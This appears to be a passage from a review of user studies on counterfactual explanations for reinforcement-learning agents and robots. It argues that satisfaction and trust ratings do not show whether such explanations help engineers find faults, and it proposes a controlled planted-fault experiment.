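| Study | Performance with counterfactuals | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Understood the agents better | No more satisfied than people without explanations |
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* | Best with clips and chart together | No significant difference in satisfaction or confidence |
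| Gajcin and Dusparic | No better | More confident, and found the explanations more useful |
| Singh and colleagues | Found the cause more often | More satisfied and more trusting |

In Huber and colleagues' Pacman experiment, 81 people had to identify the most important object for each of three agents. They averaged 0.80 correct answers out of three without counterfactuals, 1.18 with images from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with images from a newer method. But the people who saw images from the older method were less satisfied than those who saw none. In the motorway experiment, 26 of the 49 people ranked the combination of clips and chart last, although it gave the best results.

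A developer therefore learns little from ratings about whether an explanation works. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which did not involve robots, found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores and that people were satisfied even with placebo explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic's result is the most worrying for safety, because an engineer who feels more confident without being more accurate may stop looking for the fault too soon.

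Several recent studies of driving and robots asked people only for ratings or preferences. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, found that people preferred explanations from their causal method to those from rival methods. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants judged explanations that other people had written for a self-driving car's actions. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), 80 people rated how competent a robot seemed in original and counterfactual versions of the same scenes. Ratings and preferences can help designers choose what a robot should do or say, but they aren't evidence that anyone would notice a fault.

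Higher trust can be a bad result. Singh and colleagues' agents were deliberately brittle, so people who understood the agents better arguably had reason to trust them less. But the increase in trust is hard to interpret because at least one question was about "the tool", and some participants may have been rating the error reports instead of the robot.

Realistic images could make unearned trust more common, although none of these experiments varied realism alone. Some of Huber and colleagues' participants complained about visual flaws, so cleaner images might well have pleased them more, even if those images misrepresented the agent.

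### When one counterfactual seems to be the whole cause

Love and colleagues' robot often had several valid reasons for a decision and picked one at random. Two people who asked about the same decision could therefore have formed different ideas of what the robot responds to. An engineer who sees only one of the two sufficient explanations for the simulated crash faces the same problem.

A counterfactual can also suggest a motive that does not exist. Suppose the robot says it would have approached Person C if Person C had seemed more interested. Love and colleagues point out that a listener might conclude that the robot had wanted to talk to Person C all along and settled for Person A.

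People with technical training can make similar mistakes. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) reports a study of 24 people with a background in AI, some of whom saw rules describing which changes would reverse a model's decisions. Of eight participants shown these rules, seven concluded that the changes were biased against some group, but none described the bias correctly. To do that, they needed to know how many people each rule applied to. A single counterfactual for a robot has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how many other failures have the same cause.

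Showing the smallest change does not solve this, because people may not consider it the most relevant one. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 crowd workers which counterfactuals they preferred. Their choices matched the smallest change only 64% of the time. The study was not about robots, and it measured people's preferences, not whether the explanations helped them find faults.

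These experiments did not test showing several counterfactuals, which seems a natural remedy. Gajcin and Dusparic's program found an average of 2.36 ways to avoid each motorway crash, but for the test they chose crashes with only one way to avoid them.

Another option is to let people check their own ideas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that finds videos of an agent in situations the user specifies. In a debugging task, its users did better than people who watched a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. Six of eight participants recognised what triggered the fault as soon as they searched for it. The sample is very small, and the videos are recordings rather than counterfactuals. Still, a similar tool could let an engineer test whether a suspected cause also matters in other scenes.

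None of these experiments gave robot engineers counterfactuals for a policy they were responsible for and counted the faults they found. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that experts might benefit where novices did not. Zemni and colleagues' result offers some support for this, although their model classified photographs and did not drive a car. A direct test would plant several different faults in a robot's policy, give every engineer the same recordings and amount of time, and give counterfactuals to only half of them.
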